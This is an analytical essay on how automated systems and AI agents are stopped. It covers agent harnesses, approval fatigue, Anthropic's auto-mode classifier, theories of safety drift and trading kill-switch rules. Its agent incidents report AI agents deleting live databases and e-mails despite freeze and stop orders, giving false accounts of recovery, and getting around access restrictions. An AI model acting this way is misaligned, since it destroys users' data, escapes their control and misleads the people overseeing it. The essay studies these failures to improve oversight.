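The kill switches at Google and Cloudflare were settings that software either applied or failed to apply. People can also stop AI agents with settings and commands, but many type a message asking the agent to stop, which works only if the language model reads the message and acts on it. In February 2026, a researcher at Meta sent three such messages while her agent was deleting her email. None worked, and she had to run to the computer the agent was using. Users were also letting agents take more actions without approving each one first, so they relied more on being able to stop an agent that was already acting.

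### Five ways to interrupt an agent

A language model produces only text, and a program around it, called a harness, turns the text into actions. The harness sends the model the user's instructions and a record of the work so far, and the model replies with a request, such as running a command that lists files. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or somebody interrupts the loop.

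| Method | What it acts on | Does the model have to obey? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The harness, which holds an action until the user accepts it | No | The user may accept without reading |
| Stop button or stop command | The harness, which ends the loop | No | Work already started elsewhere may continue |
| Typed message | The model, the next time the harness calls it | Yes | The model may ignore it or read it too late |
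| Ending the process | The computer that runs the harness | No | The user needs access to that computer |
| Revoking credentials | The outside services that the agent uses | No | The agent may find other credentials |

Only the typed message depends on the model, but users can easily mistake it for one of the other controls. When approval prompts are on, the harness holds each action until the user answers, whatever the model writes. If the user instead types "ask me before you delete anything", the harness only adds the sentence to the record, and nothing stops a deletion if the model requests one anyway.

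A stop command can also look exactly like an ordinary message. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people often control through a messaging app. Its *FAQ* lists 20 English phrases, such as "stop" and "please stop", that make the harness end the current run if the phrase is the whole message. By default, any other message goes to the model as guidance for the work in progress. To end a background process that the agent has started, the user has to ask the agent, so stopping it also depends on the model.

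### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. To see how supervision varied with experience, it compared users who signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. At the time, Claude Code requested approval for each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent.

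More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. In the study, a turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, users need to be in a position to intervene but don't need to approve every step. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical of the same figures, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

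The figures fit Anthropic's explanation but don't prove it. Each rate is an average over all of a group's sessions, so the people who turned approvals off may not be the ones who interrupt more. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and people who use the tool that heavily probably differ from beginners in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

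Most interruptions were not emergency stops. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures show that users can interrupt and often do, but not how quickly they would notice a dangerous action.

How closely people watch an agent probably depends on how long it works. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch from start to finish. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic also studied other companies' agents built on its models and found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. It regards both figures as upper limits.

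Users approve an action before the agent takes it but usually interrupt afterwards, so the two are not interchangeable. An agent waiting for approval does nothing, so the user can take as long as necessary to decide. Without an approval prompt, the agent keeps acting until the user notices a problem and stops it. About 0.8 per cent of the 998,481 actions in Anthropic's sample, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. For those, interruption can replace approval only if the user is quick enough to prevent the action.

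### Approving without reading

Approval prompts protect users only if users read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts and attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions also began in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

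Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they evidently read some of what they are shown. Finding out whether they would catch a dangerous command requires a test that shows them one.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

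The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would do them no harm. People probably take more care with their own files, so the figure for ordinary use may be higher than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that it was replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers did worse as the session went on, and that decline is the best evidence here for fatigue.

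Fatigue and active monitoring can occur together. A programmer may approve routine prompts without reading them and still notice when the agent starts working on the wrong problem. That programmer would interrupt often but also approve a dangerous command that looked like the previous fifty.

### An automatic check in place of the prompt

Waymo reduced its cars' requests for confirmation after people could not answer them quickly enough. Anthropic instead gave most of the approving to a second model. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this feature as a preview on 24 March. In auto mode, the second model reviews risky actions before the harness carries them out. It sees the user's messages and the actions the agent requests. The designers withheld the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one could not influence the decision.

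Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught

937 + 6 = 943,

or 89.6 per cent, so adding a person to the automatic check would hardly have helped.

Auto mode did less well in an earlier test on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and auto mode missed about nine of them (17 per cent). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic describes switching to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

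When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually keeps working. The harness passes it the refusal with an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness returns to manual approval, or ends the process if no user is present. Like the counter in Knight's old router, this limit works at the speed of the system it controls. At Anthropic, auto mode caught an agent that was about to end processes on roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster. A person would have had very little time to react.

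Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions on 14 August 2026. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. Cursor, a rival programming tool, has a similar feature. Its automatic reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats. People may read these rare prompts more carefully, as they seem to do with plans, but they also get less practice at judging commands.

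### Replit, July 2025: a freeze made of words

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it on a project whose live database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the database anyway, according to Fortune (2025).

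The stop path failed at the third step, getting the command through. Lemkin had decided to freeze changes before the deletion, but nothing in Replit's software seems to have enforced his decision. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that Replit was working on a planning-only mode, which suggests that the freeze had been an instruction to the model rather than a setting. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones automatically. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, even if it ignores instructions.

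The recovery also went wrong at first, because Lemkin relied on the agent to tell him whether he could get the data back. The agent said a rollback would not work, but Lemkin later recovered the data himself. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's own guide described a rollback that covered database changes.

The agent also produced an apology that described panicking and ignoring orders, which many news reports repeated. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, in response to a question, so it may be as unreliable as the advice about the rollback. Command logs would be better evidence of what happened.

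### OpenClaw, February 2026: stop messages that did not match

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. OpenClaw ran on a Mac mini at her home, and she followed its work from her phone.

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. When the record becomes too long, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent then began deleting emails. Her weeks of success with a small inbox had not tested this situation, because the agent had not lost the instruction there.

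Willison (2026), a software developer, reposted Yue's account on his blog and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she could stop it only by killing all the processes on the Mac mini. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of e-mails.

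Within about a minute, Yue noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent, but her three orders had no effect. A change to OpenClaw's code, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows the likely reason. Before that change, the harness recognized a stop command only if the entire message was one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. If Yue was using the earlier version, none of her orders matched and the harness treated them as ordinary text for the model, whereas the single word "stop" would probably have worked.

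People tend to add words in an emergency, so a stop command that works only as an exact phrase can fail when it is needed. European rules for machinery require stop controls that an operator can use without hesitation, and a list of exact phrases that a frightened user has to remember falls far short of that standard.

The developers soon extended the list. The release notes in OpenClaw (2026) include "stop openclaw", and the new code also recognises "stop don't do anything", the exact words of Yue's second order. An early version of the change deliberately excluded "do not do that", presumably because people also use it for ordinary corrections, but the developers added the phrase before the release. All three of Yue's orders would now stop the agent. The list in the OpenClaw FAQ still doesn't include "stop deleting my e-mail", and it no longer includes "wait".

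The longer list makes an emergency message more likely to match, but users still have to guess which words count. OpenClaw has a setting that makes every new message end the current run. This removes the guesswork, but users would also stop the agent whenever they added a detail. A stop button always visible on the phone would avoid both problems.

The agent's own remedy was weaker, because it was again text that the model has to read and follow. In its reply to Yue, the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a rule to its memory requiring her approval in future. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The mistake was easy to make, because an instruction to ask first and an enforced approval prompt look the same as long as the model obeys.

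### PocketOS, April 2026: nine seconds

Yue had time to try to stop her agent, but PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies, had almost none. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's live database and the attached backups in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by its founder, Crane.

The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In an unrelated file it found an access token, a kind of password for programs. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control over everything the company kept at Railway. Railway deleted the volume after a single request, without asking for confirmation.

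Detection and decision failed here because there was no time for either. To use a stop button, someone would have had to read the command, understand it and press the button within seconds. Revoking the agent's credentials beforehand would have helped only if PocketOS had known about this token, and Crane writes that the company had no idea what the token could do.

The backups failed for the same reason as Tokyo's three ways of halting the market. Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental companies for bookings that were no longer in the system. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026) reports that the lost data eventually came back, and advises caution about details that come from the agent's own account.

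Crane blames Cursor and Railway much more than the model, and he has an obvious interest in doing so, since his company had left the token in a file that the agent could read. But his main technical argument is persuasive. The project's written rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked, but those rules were only advice to the model, whereas Railway could have enforced a confirmation whatever the model did.

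Controls in the software can fail too. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order but ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a serious bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent to planning. Like any other safety device, a planning mode needs to be tested to see whether it blocks actions.

### A false tip that went unnoticed for months

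On 18 July 2026, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. It was carrying out a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

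The warning came 81 days after the action. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the incident. If so, most of the delay was in detecting the incident, not in notifying the police. A person supervising the test could have stopped the action in seconds, but it was over by the time anyone knew there was a reason to stop it.

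The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw or got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic assessed the harm as minimal in every case it had identified. It described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

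Automatic checks are harder to design when an agent keeps trying after a refusal. A harness that refuses an action and tells the agent to find another route relies on the agent to choose an acceptable one, and in these cases Claude chose badly. The limit of three refusals in a row helps only if the check flags each new attempt as a violation.

The Philadelphia case was not the only one detected slowly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company found a security incident from January that an earlier search of its records had missed. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. This prevents similar actions in those tests even if people review the records slowly, but it isn't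 an option for agents whose users want them to use the web.

### Agents that work while nobody is watching

An agent that runs day and night is harder to watch and interrupt. In February 2026, Goldman quoted a post by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis about waking up to find that an agent had organised files and booked travel. Bret Greenstein, an AI executive at a consulting firm, compared such an agent to a toddler who needs constant supervision. He would let it scan messages overnight but not answer customers. Other users slept badly because they kept checking on their agents.

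Models have improved since then, and companies now rely on agents that work unattended. Anthropic reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has its engineers review the results in the morning. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams.

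Suppose an agent takes one action every three seconds and its user looks at it every five minutes. A fault that begins at a random moment will continue for two and a half minutes on average before the user looks, which is 50 actions. With four agents, the user might look at each one only every 20 minutes, and the average rises to 200. If an agent works through an eight-hour night, it is

4 hours × 1,200 actions an hour = 4,800 actions.

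None of these figures includes the time the user needs to understand the problem and stop the agent. An automatic check can respond much sooner, but only to actions it classifies as dangerous. Each deletion in Yue's inbox was an ordinary e-mail command, and it was wrong because it violated an instruction that had dropped out of the record.

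## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sorts thirteen cases by the step of the stop path that failed, the main pressure behind the failure, and the state of the stop when people needed it. A stop counts as "lost" if it would once have worked but a later change disabled it. It counts as "never built" if no control existed for the purpose. It counts as "intact" if it still worked in ordinary conditions but was inadequate in the situation that arose, usually because nobody had tested it in those conditions.

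| Case | Step that failed | Main pressure | State of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buncefield, 2005 | Detecting | Rising volume | Switch lost; stop button never connected |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Halting | Redundancy, which hid faults | Lost |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Deciding | Speed | Counter lost; automatic cut-off never built |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Settling | Autonomy creep | Two pilot controls lost |
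| Tokyo Stock Exchange, 2020 | Getting the command through | Shared parts | Intact, but untested without the disk |
| Facebook, 2021 | Getting the command through | Shared parts | Intact, but untested without the backbone |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Getting the command through | Speed | Intact, but slower than the fault |
| Replit, July 2025 | Getting the command through | Autonomy creep | Never built |
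| AWS, October 2025 | Detecting and deciding | Redundancy | Intact, but repair by hand untested |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Settling | Speed | Intact, but untested on that kind of rule |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Settling | Rising volume | Intact, but overloaded |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Getting the command through | Autonomy creep | Intact, but probably only for six exact words |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Detecting and deciding | Speed | Never built |

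Getting the command through was the main problem in five cases, more than any other. Halting was the main problem only on the Deepwater Horizon. In the three settling cases, the stop took effect but did not leave the system in a safe state.

Four pressures (speed, redundancy, autonomy creep and shared parts) account for eleven of the thirteen cases. In the other two, Buncefield and Waymo, the work had grown beyond what the people responding to it could handle. Facebook's inclusion is debatable because its engineers were trying to restart a service rather than stop one, and PocketOS could also be classified under autonomy creep.

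### Lost stops and missing ones

Only four of the thirteen organisations had lost a stop, and most of these losses were not gradual. At Buncefield a contractor left off a padlock, and on the Deepwater Horizon somebody wired a coil backwards. Boeing removed its two controls on purpose. Knight's loss of its counter comes closest to drift, because it became dangerous through several reasonable steps over seven years.

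Knight's failure was also partly one of design, because the firm never built an automatic cut-off. Reconnecting the counter would have made Power Peg safe but left the router exposed to every other fault that could produce unwanted orders. A cut-off would have been a broader remedy, limiting the loss from all of them.

Testing can reveal that a stop mechanism no longer works, but not that a needed one was never built. Knight's compliance reviews passed for this reason. PocketOS could likewise have tested a stop button every day without learning that its hosting company would delete a volume after a single request. To find a missing stop, engineers have to start from each kind of harm a system could do and work out what would prevent it.

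The seven intact stops needed tests under worse conditions, such as a trial halt in Tokyo with the disk disconnected.

### Theories of drift

Jens Rasmussen, who began by designing safety systems for industrial plants, concluded that safe practices decay because ordinary work pushes people towards danger. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes three boundaries on how people can work: economic failure, too much work, and unsafe performance. Managers push away from the first and workers from the second, so practice tends to move towards the third. Breaking one of several defences has no immediate visible effect, so under cost pressure the defences tend to decay. This fits Buncefield best, where busy supervisors used safety alarms as a routine signal. It explains little about Cloudflare's kill switch, which had contained the same mistake for years.

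The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying space shuttles with known flaws. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before the Challenger disaster in 1986, and foam debris had been a familiar problem before the loss of Columbia in 2003. Her *System Effects* explains that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Recurring damage came to seem normal, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Buncefield's gauge, which stuck 14 times and usually came free, fits this pattern closely. Tokyo's disk setting fits it poorly because it produced no anomaly for anyone to get used to.

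Vaughan also describes structural secrecy, in which the people responsible for oversight depend on information from the project they oversee. That fits the 737 MAX, where an official agreed to remove MCAS from the manual without knowing that Boeing had made the system stronger.

Scott Snook developed the idea of practical drift from a 1994 accident in which US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, sets out his four stages:

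1. Planners write strict rules for the worst case.
2. People follow the rules but find that many are unnecessary on an ordinary day.
3. Each group adapts the rules to its own work.
4. An emergency requires the groups to work closely together, and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

The approval prompts of AI agents fit the first three stages well because users learn to approve them without reading them. Cloudflare's December outage fits badly because the engineers followed their written procedure.

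Snook's theory may not be independent support for Rasmussen's. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) argues that Snook's central idea is Rasmussen's and rejects Snook's analysis of the accident's causes.

Sidney Dekker's theory of drift into failure focuses on small steps. His main example is an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed in 2000 after the thread wore out in the mechanism that tilted its tail. His paper *Why we need new accident models* traces how often mechanics were supposed to grease that mechanism.

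| Year | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

No step after 1985 lengthened the interval by more than about 60 per cent, but together the changes made it at least seven times as long as the manufacturer had advised. Dekker's explanation is that an airline can easily measure the time and money it saves, but not the safety it gives up, so each uneventful flight seems to justify the next extension. Waymo faced the same imbalance when it decided to reduce confirmations, although no accident has shown that decision to be wrong. Replit fits this pattern least well because it had no enforced freeze to relax.

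Engineers can sometimes estimate the safety they are giving up. The airline also extended the interval between checks for wear, from 2,500 to about 9,550 flight hours. In the proof-test formula λT/2, the average chance of an undetected fault is proportional to the interval, so it rises by a factor of

9,550 ÷ 2,500 ≈ 3.8,

whatever the failure rate λ. The real increase was probably larger, because a thread is more likely to fail as it wears.

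Software engineers have a related idea called architectural erosion. Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, define it as violations of a system's architecture and compare it to removing load-bearing walls from a building. They also describe a milder problem, architectural drift, in which engineers lose sight of the architecture, its form becomes less clear, and violations become easier to make. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) describes erosion more simply as a gap between the intended and the implemented architecture.

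Knight's system needed the counter, but it looked unnecessary because nobody was using that part of the system. The race condition at AWS also fits the pattern, since the original design was correct and later changes broke it. Tokyo's emergency halt does not fit, because the software matched its design and the mistake was the designers' choice to keep the list of shares on the shared disk.

### Hindsight

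Investigators who know how a case ended can easily pick out the decisions that led there and present them as a gradual decline. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) calls drift a "mystifying construct" that ignores engineering design principles and people's economic reasons for optimising their work.

Vaughan's research shows how misleading hindsight can be. She began by looking for misconduct at NASA and chose three decisions that the official investigation had described as rule violations. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts that in the thirteenth month of the project she discovered that all three had followed NASA's rules. She abandoned her hypothesis and started again.

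Documents written before an accident provide a partial answer. The greasing intervals and the list of changes to Tokyo's disk device both got longer, whether or not anyone later looked back. But an airline adjusts many maintenance intervals, and most extensions probably do no harm. Dekker accepts that people can link such decisions to risk only in hindsight. The records can therefore show that a practice changed, but not that a sensible person at the time should have seen the danger.

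### Selection

All thirteen cases became known because something went wrong, so the table cannot show how often stops fail. In several cases a stop did work, such as Google's red button and AWS's failover switch, but investigators described these only because of the outages around them. Bisbey wrote in 2014 that everything then known about practical drift came from studying accidents.

Suppose investigators find gradual relaxation of safety practices in 90 per cent of the organisations that have an accident. If 80 per cent of accident-free organisations have relaxed their practices too, then finding relaxation multiplies the odds that an organisation belongs to the accident group by only

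0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1.

If a sign is present in 90 per cent of organisations that have accidents and 10 per cent of those that don't, seeing it raises the odds of an accident ninefold. Accident reports provide evidence only for the first figure, so we cannot tell from them whether the sign is a useful warning or an ordinary feature of working life.

Incident reports don't solve this problem, because people report departures from the current standard. Dekker points out that missing a wear check at 2,500 hours could have counted as an incident before 1985, but by 1996 the longer interval was the standard. The number of reported incidents can therefore stay low while the standard weakens.

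### Fitting every accident and predicting none

*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) examines Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems with tightly linked parts are prone to accidents. It concludes that the theory does not appear falsifiable, partly because a long safe record never rules out a future accident. The same criticism applies to the broadest claims about drift. Dekker writes that "All open systems are continually adrift inside their safety envelopes." If that is true, finding drift in one system does not show whether it is more dangerous than another.

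In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) defends explanations that don't predict. He argues that preventing accidents requires learning which changes would have prevented past ones, not forecasting the next one. He is defending a rival model and criticises Dekker, but his argument could also help drift theorists. For example, TAV's pin prevents a lever from dropping regardless of which theory of Buncefield is right.

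Rasmussen would be less satisfied with the pin. He thought that if a safety measure removed the immediate cause of an accident, another cause would very likely trigger it later. An organisation with a limited budget has to choose between repairing particular devices and reducing the pressure on its staff, and it needs a theory that makes predictions to make that choice.

The table suggests that the theories can rule out some cases if researchers define them strictly. Practical drift requires a gap between written procedure and practice, so it does not cover Cloudflare, where the two matched. Tokyo's emergency halt does not count as architectural erosion because there was no gap between its design and its software. Researchers can't rule out cases this way if they use "drift" for any accident with a long history.

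### Evidence that would settle it

*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) argues that safety researchers should study work rather than accidents. For stops, they could study records of routine tests, including when staff tested each stop, under what conditions, how long it took and whether it worked. Chemical plants that follow IEC 61511 already have to keep test records. Records of successful real stops would also help if they included the time from fault to safe state.

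To test whether drift makes stops fail, researchers could compare stops in systems that engineers had changed often with stops in systems they had hardly changed. The stops should have gone untested for the same length of time, because random breakdowns also make failures more common as time passes. If drift matters, stops in the frequently changed systems should fail more often. To test Rasmussen's version, researchers would also have to compare organisations under strong and weak cost pressure.

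If stops fail 10 per cent of tests in the much-changed systems and 2 per cent in the others, such a study would need only about 140 tests in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Researchers would have to choose the systems before knowing the results, and include those that had never had an accident.

### Why a stop decays faster than a function in daily use

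Stops can decay even without cost pressure or a long series of relaxed standards. Suppose engineers make 50 changes a year to the refund program, and each has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the stop command. If nobody tests the command, the chance that it is broken after a year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The same changes may be just as likely to break the payments. But the program makes 10 payments a second, so customers and staff soon notice the fault and engineers repair it. A broken stop command stays broken until somebody tries to use it. Engineers who are equally careful with both could therefore end the year with working payments and a 39 per cent chance that the stop command is broken.

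Routine measurement adds to this difference. Companies track speed and uptime (the share of time a service is available), and managers can reward people for improving them. An engineer who makes the refund program ten times faster can show the improvement the same afternoon. Unless somebody also times the stop path, nobody will see how much more harm the next fault could do.

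## Rules that require a working stop

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the US stock market fell by almost 10 per cent before it began to recover. Futures on the S&P 500 share index, traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, fell with it until the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Unlike the halts in Tokyo, this stop worked when it was needed, and prices rose once trading resumed.

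Legislators have since written rules that require stops, first for trading firms and more recently for AI. A rule can require only that a stop exists. Tokyo's exchange would have met such a rule on the morning its three halts failed. A rule can also require someone to show periodically that the stop works.

### Five seconds in Chicago

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Many traders limit their losses with stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. When buyers are scarce, one of these sales can push the price low enough to trigger another stop order.

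In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), the executive chairman of the exchange's parent company described such a chain to a Senate subcommittee. Several sellers drove the price from just under 1,070 points to 1,062 within about a second. A stop order for 150 contracts then took it to 1,060.25 and triggered other stop orders, which took it to 1,059. A second order for 150 contracts took it to 1,056, where there were more stop orders.

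The exchange had set a limit of 6 points, about half a per cent of the index, on how far a chain of stop orders could move this contract. The fall from 1,062 to 1,056 reached that limit at 1:45:28 p.m. Chicago time, and the software stopped matching buyers with sellers. During the pause traders could change or cancel their orders and enter new ones, as long as they named a price. Trading reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes.

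No person could have done this in time. At its fastest the price fell 12.75 points in half a second, and at that speed it covers 6 points in

6 ÷ 25.5 ≈ 0.24 seconds.

The exchange's pause had other advantages over a trading firm's own switch besides speed. The exchange did not have to find out which firm or program was responsible, as Knight's staff spent most of 45 minutes trying to do, because its software reacted to the price. Nobody had to decide at the time whether stopping was worthwhile, since the exchange had set the limit beforehand. The pause also ran on the exchange's computers, so a fault in a trader's network or login could not block it. It left the market in a safe state, with no trades taking place and everyone free to withdraw. In Tokyo, by contrast, engineers cut off the brokers while order matching continued.

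Duffy had an interest in praising his own exchange, and a single event isn't enough to show that the price would have kept falling without the pause. A fund that tracks the same index turned upwards at about the same moment, although it traded on the stock market, which had no such pause. The futures may have pulled the fund up, or buyers may have been about to return anyway. The recovery was also incomplete. According to the industry association FIA, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but far fewer orders were waiting than before.

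The safeguards on individual shares were easier to get around. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture at 1:46:10. Less than two minutes later, somebody sold Accenture shares for one cent. Duffy believed that orders had moved to other exchanges, which had no matching safeguard. The market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all trading after a large fall, did not operate because the fall was just short of 10 per cent, and at that time of day it took 20 per cent to trigger a halt.

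An advisory committee to the US regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The pause also does not stop a program that is still running when trading resumes. It could have interrupted a router like Knight's for a few seconds at a time, but someone would still have had to turn it off.

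### What European trading firms must be able to do

The European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to have their own kill switch. The rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a version after leaving the Union. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, calls an effective kill function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

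Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight, because most of the harm came from orders that had already gone through and from new ones that kept coming. Other provisions of RTS 6 address these problems. Firms need arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market and for managing the positions it leaves behind. They must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself. Once it reaches the limit, the system has to switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight had a similar counter until its engineers disconnected it in 2005.

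The rules also cover the people who might have to order a stop. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an event. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or always be able to reach someone who does. Firms must periodically test their communication channels to check that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

Under a rule reproduced by Better Regulation, exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for example at the member's request, and to suspend its access on their own initiative. A firm that has lost control of its systems can therefore telephone the exchange to have its orders cancelled. This second route is valuable because it shares little with the firm's own stop mechanism.

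### A yearly test at double the load

RTS 6 also requires evidence that these controls work. Each year the firm's risk managers must assess its trading systems and write a validation report. Internal auditors check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm has to correct any deficiencies. As part of the assessment, the firm must test whether its controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy traffic. It tests them at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the past six months, and at twice its highest trading volume in that period.

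This goes further than Knight's yearly reviews under the US market access rule, in which staff mostly listed the firm's controls. A firm that runs its kill function under double the load at least finds out whether it cancels orders.

The European Commission requires firms to run the test without affecting live trading. This is sensible because a mistaken cancellation could cost customers money, but a copy of the system may differ from the live one. If Knight had tested a copy with the new code on every server, it would have missed the old code on the eighth. A copy may also use separate logins and network connections, so a successful test does not prove that the command will get through on the live system. And doubling the message volume of the busiest day in the past six months simulates a busy market, but a runaway program can send messages at a rate unrelated to past trading.

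A year between tests may also be too long for software. Chemical plants base the interval between proof tests on how often a device is likely to fail, but RTS 6 sets a one-year interval for every firm, however often its engineers change the code. Suppose the refund program again has 50 changes a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of breaking the stop command, and that each test finds any fault and engineers repair it at once.

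| Time between tests | Chance the stop is broken just before a test | Average over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 39% | 21% |
| Three months | 12% | 6% |
| One month | 4% | 2% |

With yearly tests, an emergency at a random moment would find the stop broken about one time in five.

Before a substantial update, firms must also follow a testing method that ensures staff can switch the algorithm off if market stress makes it necessary. If firms tested the stop before every change, the figures in the table would fall close to zero. But the requirement covers only substantial updates, and the changes behind the Knight and Tokyo failures looked minor.

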